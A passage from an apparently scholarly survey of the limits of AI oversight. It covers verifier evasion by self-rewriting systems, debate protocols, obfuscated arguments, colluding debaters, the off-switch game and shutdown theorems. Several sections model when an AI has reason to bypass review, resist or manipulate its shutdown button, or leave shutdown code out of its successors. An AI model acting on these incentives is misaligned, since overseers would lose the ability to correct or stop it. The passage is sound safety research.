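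Theorem 9 proves that such a sequence exists, but not that it is likely. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this and writes that whether a real system ever follows one is an empirical question. But a system would not have to follow one purely by chance. If it chooses its successors by their scores on a known set of tests, it will favour versions that do well on those tests, whether or not they are safe elsewhere.

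Engineers can defeat the construction by choosing the test inputs at random after the new version is final. A version that behaves unsafely on 1% of uses has about a 5% chance of passing 300 such tests. A set of n tests can miss failures much rarer than 3/n, but it will almost certainly catch a version that fails on nearly all inputs, as in Proposition 1, if the tests match the conditions of use.

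Engineers can also read the code. In the program from Proposition 1, they would find an instruction to behave safely up to input t and unsafely after that. Reading the code can also establish facts about infinitely many inputs. For example, a proof of a few lines shows that a program that doubles any integer it is given always returns an even number. Gumbau Mezquita writes that any computable verifier must inspect some finite window, and that finiteness alone is enough for evasion. This is true of verifiers that only watch behaviour but not of verifiers that work from the code, so Theorem 9 does not apply to the latter.

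He also considers certifying a system at 99.9% confidence, letting it change once, then stopping it and certifying it again, which he thinks is the procedure closest to current industry practice. He uses Proposition 1 to argue that this leaves a hidden risk. The figures for a constant 0.1% risk show this more directly, if each approved version independently has that chance of being unsafe.

### Agarwal's two impossibilities

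In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that nobody can certify a system as aligned over an open-ended range of inputs. One of the paper's two reasons is computational. For feedforward networks, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers, checking that a rule holds for every input is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that is always right. For Turing-complete systems, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not strictly Turing-complete, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

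The other reason is statistical. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of those may differ elsewhere. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if x is greater than a fixed number θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different answers only when x is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.06, so tests on other inputs cannot show which one is aligned.

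Agarwal also calculates the range of aligned classifiers that a sound verifier must reject. Any n test points leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned classifiers is in the middle of that gap, the verifier must reject all the aligned classifiers in the gap, which take up half of it. This half is 0.05 wide with nine evenly spaced tests and 0.0005 wide with 999.

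This bound holds only if the boundary falls in the worst place for the chosen tests. In the example, engineers know the boundary is 0.05, so they can test x = 0.05. If the answer is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. They would wrongly reject only the classifier with θ = 0.05. They could also read θ in the program.

The statistical result therefore holds for people who see only a system's answers, but Agarwal states it for every sound and fast verifier. Agarwal also claims that the result would still hold if someone found fast methods for NP-hard problems like this one. But engineers could use such methods to check some rules over a whole continuous region from a network's parameters, without testing points one by one.

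In an experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs, certified parts of the square covering up to 49% of its area. It was inconclusive for parts covering 64% or more, and for the whole square it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theory, but the method did certify infinitely many inputs. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square, in which case no sound method could certify all of it.

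The paper is more useful on what engineers can achieve if they give up one of three properties:

| What they give up | What they can still guarantee | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A correct verdict on every system of a given kind | Exact solvers, for networks of moderate size with bounded inputs |
| Coverage of all inputs | The rule holds for every input in a stated region | Interval bound propagation and similar methods |
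| Soundness | The chance of approving a misaligned system is at most ε | Benchmarks and adversarial testing, if someone can establish ε |

Agarwal places all current methods of evaluating alignment in the last row, and points out that nobody has a true measure of alignment that could establish ε. Agarwal asks developers to state which property they have given up, what their guarantee covers and what falls outside it. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on an internal test set, and the result put no bound on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

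*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's results as a limit on any general procedure for certifying alignment, but acknowledges that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Its examples of narrow tasks with explicit targets include an agent that may take only approved actions.

The second row of the table has an advantage for a system that rewrites itself, because a sound certificate has no error rate that could build up over many rewrites, although each successor needs a new certificate. The risk is that the system will meet inputs outside the certified region. Agarwal thinks making the region match real use is harder than the verification. Engineers could have the system refer any input outside the region to a person, but this would mean more interruptions.

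### How much risk is tolerable

Yampolskiy holds that partial safety is worthless where extinction is possible. There is a reasonable case for a very strict limit on the risk, even if not for a limit of zero. With eight billion people, a 0.1% risk of extinction corresponds to eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Nobody could learn from the failure, and most of the people exposed to the risk would have had no say in taking it.

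A risk limit of zero is hard to defend, because no physical system meets it. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that complete guarantees are impossible partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. This applies to reactors and vaccine laboratories as well as to AI. Refusing to build a system can also be risky. If humanity faced a 0.3% chance of extinction from other causes, and an AI could remove that risk while adding a 0.1% risk, people would be safer with it. The tolerable risk therefore depends on the alternatives, including whether people could get the same benefit later at a lower risk.

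Yampolskiy thinks the risk is large. He writes that without an effective safety programme we are facing "an almost guaranteed event" that could cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who would accept a risk of one in a million can agree with him that a nearly certain catastrophe is intolerable, and disagree with him mainly about the size of hₜ.

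## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

Reviewers are more likely to approve a bad rewrite if each version of a system is harder to understand than the last. Most claims about a capability threshold assume more than this, that past some gap in ability the weaker party cannot judge the stronger one at all. Rudnick needed such a premise for his third step, and Yampolskiy relies on one when he infers from an AI's greater intelligence that humans cannot control it.

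The premise that a weaker overseer cannot check a stronger system is plausible when the overseer works alone. A novice who looks at a single move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go better than any human, cannot tell whether the move is good. But as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate*, the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first copy for the best answer to that, and continue until the game is over, when the novice only has to count the score.

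### A tower of supervisors

If people cannot judge an AI system, they could ask a second system to judge it and a third to judge the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a guarantee. In his Theorem 8, M₀ is the system to be controlled, and each supervisor Mₙ₊₁ has to certify that Mₙ is safe. He assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete and also modifies itself by a disruptive rule, the kind his Theorem 7 covers. He infers that no algorithm can tell whether a supervisor will still do its job correctly after its next rewrite. Each added supervisor would itself need certifying, so any finite chain of supervisors ends with one that is uncertified.

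He gives a reason for only half of this assumption. He argues that a supervisor must be Turing-complete because, to verify everything a Turing-complete system might do, it must be able to represent that behaviour. He gives no reason why it must modify itself. If engineers leave the supervisor's code alone, each version is identical to the one before, so a safe version never has an unsafe successor and Theorem 7 does not apply. The engineers still have to establish that the supervisor works, but only once. A fixed supervisor might eventually become too weak to be useful, but Theorem 8 contains no measure of ability, so it cannot determine when.

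It is doubtful that a supervisor must be Turing-complete to check a Turing-complete system. A proof checker always finishes, so it is not Turing-complete, but it can check proofs about programs that are. Being Turing-complete also does not make a supervisor an AGI.

The proof also has a gap. Theorem 7 is about whether rewrites preserve a property P, and it requires that they sometimes destroy P. Gumbau Mezquita assumes this for the safety property that the tower is meant to certify, but applies the theorem to a different property, supervising correctly. He could repair the proof by assuming that rewrites sometimes destroy this property too, but the repaired theorem would still rule out only a universal method.

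Gumbau Mezquita combines Theorem 8 with a result about weak overseers that is closely related to his Theorem 9. If an overseer sees only a system's answers on a fixed set of inputs, a rewrite can make the system unsafe on some other input without the overseer noticing. He concludes that in scalable oversight, which tries to let weaker parties oversee stronger ones, an overseer is either too weak to see the violation or too strong for anyone to certify.

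"Weak" here means that the overseer sees little, not that it is less capable. A superintelligence that saw only the same answers would also miss the change. Like Theorem 9, the result does not cover overseers that read the code, so a fixed program that reads the code fits neither side of the dilemma.

### Checking what you could not find

Most people would need a while to find two factors of 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. But some important claims have no short proof. For example, whether White can force a win from a chess position depends on every reply Black might make.

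Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check claims by questioning a powerful prover that may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. His friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give him strong evidence of a difference he cannot see.

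Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, although checking it alone would probably take far too long. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and lies freely. Being weaker therefore does not by itself prevent one party from checking another.

Shamir's theorem is hard to apply to AI because the verifier needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract. Whether each passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a formula. Theorists represent this judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. Shamir's protocol does not work for computations that consult an oracle.

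### Debate as a game tree

Irving and colleagues recover Shamir's result for such computations by adding a second prover. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train each system only to win. Irving and colleagues prove that for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer, and that the number of statements needed is polynomial in the length of the question.

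A small game shows why. Alice says the first player can win, and Bob denies it. Alice makes the first and third moves, Bob makes the second, and each move has two options. The table gives Alice's result for each of the eight lines of play.

| Alice's first move | Bob's reply | Alice then plays left | Alice then plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Loss | Win |
| A | D | Loss | Loss |
| B | C | Loss | Win |
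| B | D | Win | Loss |

Alice's claim is true, because after playing B she can win whatever Bob replies. The judge can check one line of play instead of the whole table. Alice plays B, Bob replies with C, Alice plays right, and the line ends in a win. If her claim were false, Bob would have a good reply to each of her first moves, and the line would end in a loss. With 40 moves instead of three, there would be about a trillion lines, and the judge would still check only one.

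Alice can win if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ H(x₀, x₁, x₂), where each x is a move and H is the judge's check of the final position. Every question in PSPACE is equivalent to a formula of this kind with polynomially many moves, so the theorem follows.

Debate can also locate an error in a long calculation. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26, with 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The second number should be 10, so Bob challenges it, and Alice has to divide her 11 primes between two smaller ranges. After about seven rounds, she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. About 40 rounds would be enough for a count of the primes below a trillion.

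The judge does not have to read the whole transcript. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), if debate can settle a question of length n, it can do so with a judge who looks at a number of places in the transcript that grows no faster than log n.

### What the debate theorem assumes

Both debaters have to play perfectly. In the table, Alice loses if she opens with A and Bob replies with D, even though her claim is true.

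The judge must also be right about the final position. If the judge mistakenly counts the line B, C, right as a loss, Bob can reply to B with C, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. One misjudged line out of eight is enough, because the debaters choose which line the judge sees. A human judge who is right about 99% of possible final statements could therefore get far more than 1% of debates wrong.

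The question must also break down into steps that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work when one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. The last step would be less clear if the question were whether a rewrite makes a system more inclined to deceive people.

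Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". Their hopes for real debates depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments must establish whether this is true in any given setting. The debaters also have to compete, but two copies of one system might cooperate to mislead the judge, especially if they can read each other's code.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it sets no limit on the gap between them and the judge. The result depends on whether the debaters are equally good and how accurately the judge assesses final statements. More capable debaters might be better at finding statements that people misjudge, which could create a threshold for human judges. That threshold would come from human psychology, which the theorem does not cover.

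### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two huge random primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But he would have to find a factor to learn which one, and common encryption methods depend on this being infeasible. Alice may not know either. Her argument is called obfuscated because neither side can find its flaw with the computing power available.

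If each round has ten claims, one of them false, and Bob can only guess which, he has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the flaw after six rounds. In this example he could show the judge the fast test, but other false claims may not be so simple to refute. The 2018 theorem still holds, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factors, but the example shows how much the theorem depends on optimal play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

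*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could check. Bob looks for a false step and points to it, and the judge checks that step. The debater who argues for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. But it works only if the whole argument is short enough to write out. For a large program, its author would have to explain in advance why every part works.

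### Betting on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the short debates of the original method and changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks it into further subclaims.
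4. They repeat this until a human can judge the remaining subclaim.

In each round, Alice wins points from Bob if she was right about the direction of his error and loses points if she was wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error.

Suppose again that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and that neither side can find it. Bob says that x is certainly not prime, but gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick one at random, say that 90% is too low and ask a human to judge it immediately. She then gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

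The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, her expected payoff is above a fixed positive level whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff low and needs not much more computing power than hers. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Some simple cases have these values:

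| Structure of the argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Ten subclaims, all of which must be true | 10 |
| A majority of studies, when two thirds support the conclusion | 4 |
| Three safeguards that all work, any one of which is enough | 1 |

Developers need fewer debates to get a useful training signal when ρ is low. In the older recursive method, with five rounds of ten subclaims each, Bob would find a hidden flaw in only one of 100,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed is roughly proportional to ρ⁵, which is about 1,000 when ρ is 4.

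Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only for accepting true claims. If Alice's argument is correct but unstable, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The method therefore resembles a sound verifier that raises false alarms, except that its guarantee holds only on average. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be unstable, and use debate for the rest.

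The theorem is further from practice than this suggests. The limit on Bob's extra effort grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also relies on a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers, to show that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof therefore does not guarantee that training will find the strategy.

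A second theorem guarantees that, for ε = 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds. But if ρ is 4 and the argument has depth five, the guarantee holds only if each of two conditions, knowing the answers and having a stable argument, fails on at most about 2.4 questions in a million. The guarantee also applies to the average over the training questions, so an AI system could satisfy it while giving wrong answers to rare but very important questions.

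An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and fixed the error became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### When everything depends on one step

The stability condition is a problem for engineers reviewing a rewrite. "This rewrite is safe" often means that every part is harmless, so one false subclaim overturns the conclusion. The argument then matches the first row of the table, where ρ equals q and the method saves nothing. Engineers could lower ρ by adding independent safeguards, so that several have to fail before anyone is harmed.

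Chen and colleagues meet a similar limit. They object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, and ask whether a single untrusted system can be enough when a computation consults an oracle, such as human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that, in general, a single system is not enough. Suppose an AI system collects a million human judgements and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so an overseer would have to check all of them.

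This impossibility theorem about weak overseers does not apply to many useful computations. Chen and colleagues show that one system is enough if the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The overseer can then check a random sample of the answers, which is likely to catch an error if there are enough errors to change the result. The AI system has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check, or it could prepare correct answers for those alone.

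The number of checks is roughly proportional to 1/ε, which is a problem when one bad passage can ruin a contract. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by asking several reviewers and taking the majority view. But if 11 people judge each of 1,000 passages, six wrong answers on one passage, out of 11,000 answers in total, can still reverse the verdict on the whole contract. The overseer would need roughly 2,000 checks, far fewer than 11,000 but still more than one per passage.

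Some of the protocols work even against a system with unlimited computing power. Others rely on cryptography and are secure only against systems that cannot break it. The cryptographic protocols do have a capability threshold, but engineers can raise it by using stronger cryptography or avoid it by choosing a protocol that doesn't rely on cryptography.

### How much communication agreement takes

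Debate lets a judge decide who is right without learning everything the debaters know. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies a more demanding task, in which people and AI systems must reach similar expectations. The model has N agents and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective.

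Nayebi proves that in some cases any method needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

The agents in this model are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and do not try to deceive one another, so making them more intelligent would not remove the need for this communication. With two agents, ten objectives and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 270 bits, ignoring the constant factor, and with a thousand objectives it gives about 27,000. These are small amounts of data. The amount becomes prohibitive only if there are enormously many objectives, for example if people want a separate one for every state of the world. The formula includes the factor N² because every pair of agents must agree, including pairs of AI systems.

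A stricter bound applies to a class of methods in which each bit of a message changes the agents' beliefs by only a limited amount. It is

M · N² · [D·ν + log(1/ε)] bits,

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. D grows very quickly. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states, and each further feature doubles the number. With 300 features, no feasible amount of communication would be enough, unless the agents began with almost identical beliefs. Nayebi also shows that agents who learn from limited samples of a huge state space will miss rare but harmful states, and recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

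The bounds depend on the number of objectives, agents and states, so they contain no capability threshold. They would affect oversight if a more capable system had to work in a larger state space or serve more objectives, which may well happen. But an overseer often needs much less than agreement. Engineers deciding whether to allow a rewrite do not have to share the system's expectations about every state of the world. If they cannot agree, they can refuse the rewrite, provided the system accepts the refusal.

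## Whether a more capable system has reason to accept correction

Engineers can refuse a rewrite or switch a system off only if the system lets them. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason not to let them, since it can do little towards the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers have studied formally which goals and beliefs would remove that reason, and whether they would still do so as the AI becomes more capable.

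### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action but does not know its value, U, to a human. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximize value for her.

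If the human knows U and never makes a mistake, she stops the action exactly when U is negative. Waiting then gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot accepts the off switch because her decision to press it is evidence that the action is bad. The robot would still have reason to guard against a power cut caused by lightning, since that would not be evidence about the action.

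An AI system can gain very little by asking before it acts. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5.

### The point at which deference ends

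People make mistakes, so suppose that the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. The action is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. If the AI acts at once, the expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If it defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and she approves it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she approves it anyway. The expected value is

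10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Deferring is at least as good as acting when p − e ≥ 2p − 1, which simplifies to e ≤ 1 − p. The AI would be wrong with probability 1 − p if it acted without asking, so it defers only if the human's error rate, e, is no higher than that. The table shows what happens if the human errs 5% of the time.

| p | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
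|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.49 | Act |

The model has a capability threshold at p = 95%, below which the AI has reason to accept human oversight and above which it does not. The relevant capability is judging what is good for this human, which an AI could be bad at even if it were a brilliant engineer. The threshold also depends on e, so an AI that explained its proposals well might make her more accurate and so have reason to defer at higher values of p.

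The result assumes that the AI pursues the human's interests, knows both error rates and maximises expected value. It also assumes that there is only one decision and that asking the human has no downside. If all this is true, the human is better off on average when an AI past the threshold ignores her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. In this model, oversight ends only where it would do more harm than good. The danger arises if the assumptions are false, for example if an AI is 99% sure without good reason.

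Developers could try to delay the threshold by making the AI less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the AI defer more but also less useful, and that the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that it is probably harder to give an AI an incentive to accept oversight when its decisions are more complex.

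### Unequal stakes and cautious reviewers

The rule e ≤ 1 − p holds only if a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and if the human is equally accurate about both. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of each option without these restrictions. Let G be the average gain from a good action and L the average loss from a bad one. Let e₁ be how often the human rejects good actions and e₂ how often she approves bad ones. It follows from their formulas that the AI prefers deferring to acting when

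p · e₁ · G < (1 − p) · (1 − e₂) · L.

The left-hand side is what her mistaken refusals cost, and the right-hand side is what her correct refusals save.

In the hotel example, a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so the assistant, though only 90% sure, stops asking once its user errs more than about 1.2% of the time. High stakes can make an AI keep asking. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 5,000, an AI that is 99.9% sure still defers to a human who errs almost a third of the time. So an AI might go on asking about potentially catastrophic actions long after its judgement surpassed ours, provided that it recognised them as such.

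In this model, rejecting any rewrite that is in doubt protects people from bad rewrites, but it also gives the AI more reason to avoid review. The engineers in an earlier example approved only 0.1% of dangerous rewrites, but they also approved only about 14% of useful ones. With equal stakes, the formula gives an AI reason to bypass them once it is more than about 54% sure that its rewrite is useful.

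### When the AI's beliefs are wrong

People most need an off switch when the developers have made a mistake that nobody noticed, possibly in the AI's own goals. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that uncertainty about human preferences does not help if the AI is uncertain about the wrong things. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the AI believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

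The faulty AI is still uncertain, but it prefers the risky action whichever possibility is true, so her orders cannot change its choice. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, more than she can gain in all the other cases together. An off switch makes no difference because the AI treats an order to shut down like any other order.

Carey then considers an AI that is hard-coded to shut down on command, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one, which gives her 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the AI can find a route to its goal that avoids the situations where the switch works. An AI of any ability can have the sign error, but finding such a route probably takes some skill.

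Neth makes a related point about the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with. For any error rate above zero, an AI stops deferring when p is high enough, and a strange prior can make p very high for no good reason. Specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the right goal, and avoiding that task was the main attraction of the off-switch game.

He also questions whether an AI will always value what it could learn by asking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent's decisions worse on average. His proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is NP-hard, so real systems can only approximate it. An AI that knows this about itself may sometimes have reason to refuse information. Even an AI that values information can listen to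 the answer and then ignore it. For example, if the hotel assistant's user errs 2% of the time, the assistant does best to book the room whatever she replies.

### When the human sees less than the AI

In the original game the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In their example, she wants to delete some files, and she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI does not know the version, but it knows whether the code for deleting the files is of a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

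| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks whether to run the code, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The AI therefore acts without asking her half the time under their best policy, even though she makes no mistakes and they have the same goal.

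Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never defers. They also prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often, so deference does not decline steadily as the AI's informational advantage grows.

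Better communication can restore her role. If the AI could tell her which type of code it had, she would approve only the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can report everything it has observed can leave the decision to the human without lowering the average payoff. Limited communication, however, sometimes makes the AI defer less. A superintelligence might observe far more than anyone could read, in which case its overseers would need a method, such as debate, for finding the part that matters.

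### Rewards for shutting down

The AI in the off-switch game decides for itself whether a human's judgement is worth having. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) look for an agent that has no reason to resist correction even if its goals are wrong. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study an agent that pursues its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button, and then receives a reward for shutting down. They prove that the agent has reason to stop people from pressing the button if the reward is too small, and to get it pressed if the reward is too large.

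Suppose that normal operation is worth 100 to the agent and that there is a 20% chance people will press its shutdown button. If the agent can prevent a press by giving up 1 unit of the value of normal operation, it will do so whenever the reward for shutting down is below 95. If it can raise the chance of a press to 90% by giving up 1 unit, it will do so whenever the reward is above about 100.1. It leaves the button alone only when the reward is between these values. If interfering means giving up 0.01 units instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 99.95 and about 100.001. More capable agents can presumably interfere while giving up less, so their designers have less room for error. Setting the reward too high is dangerous because an agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful to make people press it.

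Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down on command and won't give up any reward to change the probability of a press. But it also won't give up any reward to make sure its successors obey the button, so it leaves the shutdown code out of a new version if including it takes the slightest extra effort. This is a serious defect in a system that rewrites itself. *Human Control* (2023) therefore counts a system as shut down only if any agents it has created have stopped too.

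An indifferent agent also plans as if nobody will press the button, which can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

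*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends the opposite design, an agent whose aim is to be shut down. If it escaped human control it would switch itself off, so its escape would serve as a warning and do little harm. The paper argues that the objection that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious.

### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems about a wider class of agents. His First Theorem has six conditions, which he calls "innocuous-seeming". Roughly, the agent:

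- ranks two options in the same way whatever other options are available;
- prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C;
- prefers a higher chance of the better outcome;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- does not care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows;
- does not care how probability is divided between outcomes that it values equally.

If such an agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press whenever it can do so without giving anything up, and if it prefers a press, it will try to cause one.

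This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley's Second Theorem implies that useful agents will usually have a preference. It also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before an early or a late shutdown, and always prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each early outcome with each late one gives 36 pairs. The agent can value each early outcome equally with at most one late outcome, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs.

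According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will also make sacrifices to interfere with shutdown. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent will give up more. Patience and careful ranking make an agent useful, so Thornley sees a trade-off between usefulness and willingness to shut down. But the theorems don't specify a level of capability. A short program that ranks outcomes and plans one step ahead can meet the conditions of the First Theorem.

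These results establish what an agent will try to do, but not whether it will succeed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the First Theorem supports the much stronger claim that shutdown is catastrophically difficult. That claim would also require evidence about what the agent can do to prevent shutdown, since a program with no access to the button or its wiring can prefer to stay on and still shut down when someone presses the button.

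Thornley is exploring agents that violate completeness. A person may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and still be unable to if the musician's salary rises by £100. She does not value the two equally, because the extra £100 would then make her prefer music. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent could similarly prefer more facts to fewer for a given shutdown time but have a gap between every early outcome and every late one. It could then have no preference in any of the 36 pairs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, and treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human.

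Thornley acknowledges that his aim is narrower than corrigibility. He does not require the agent to repair a broken shutdown button or to keep accepting correction as it modifies itself. Even if developers could train an agent with the right gaps in its preferences, they would need a further reason to believe that its successors would have them too.

### When a rational agent changes its own goals

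Whether an agent's successors keep its goal depends partly on how the agent evaluates changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares different ways of doing this. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it has reason to adopt one that gives every outcome the highest possible score. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks how a change would affect its later actions. It is therefore indifferent between changing and staying the same, and may do either.

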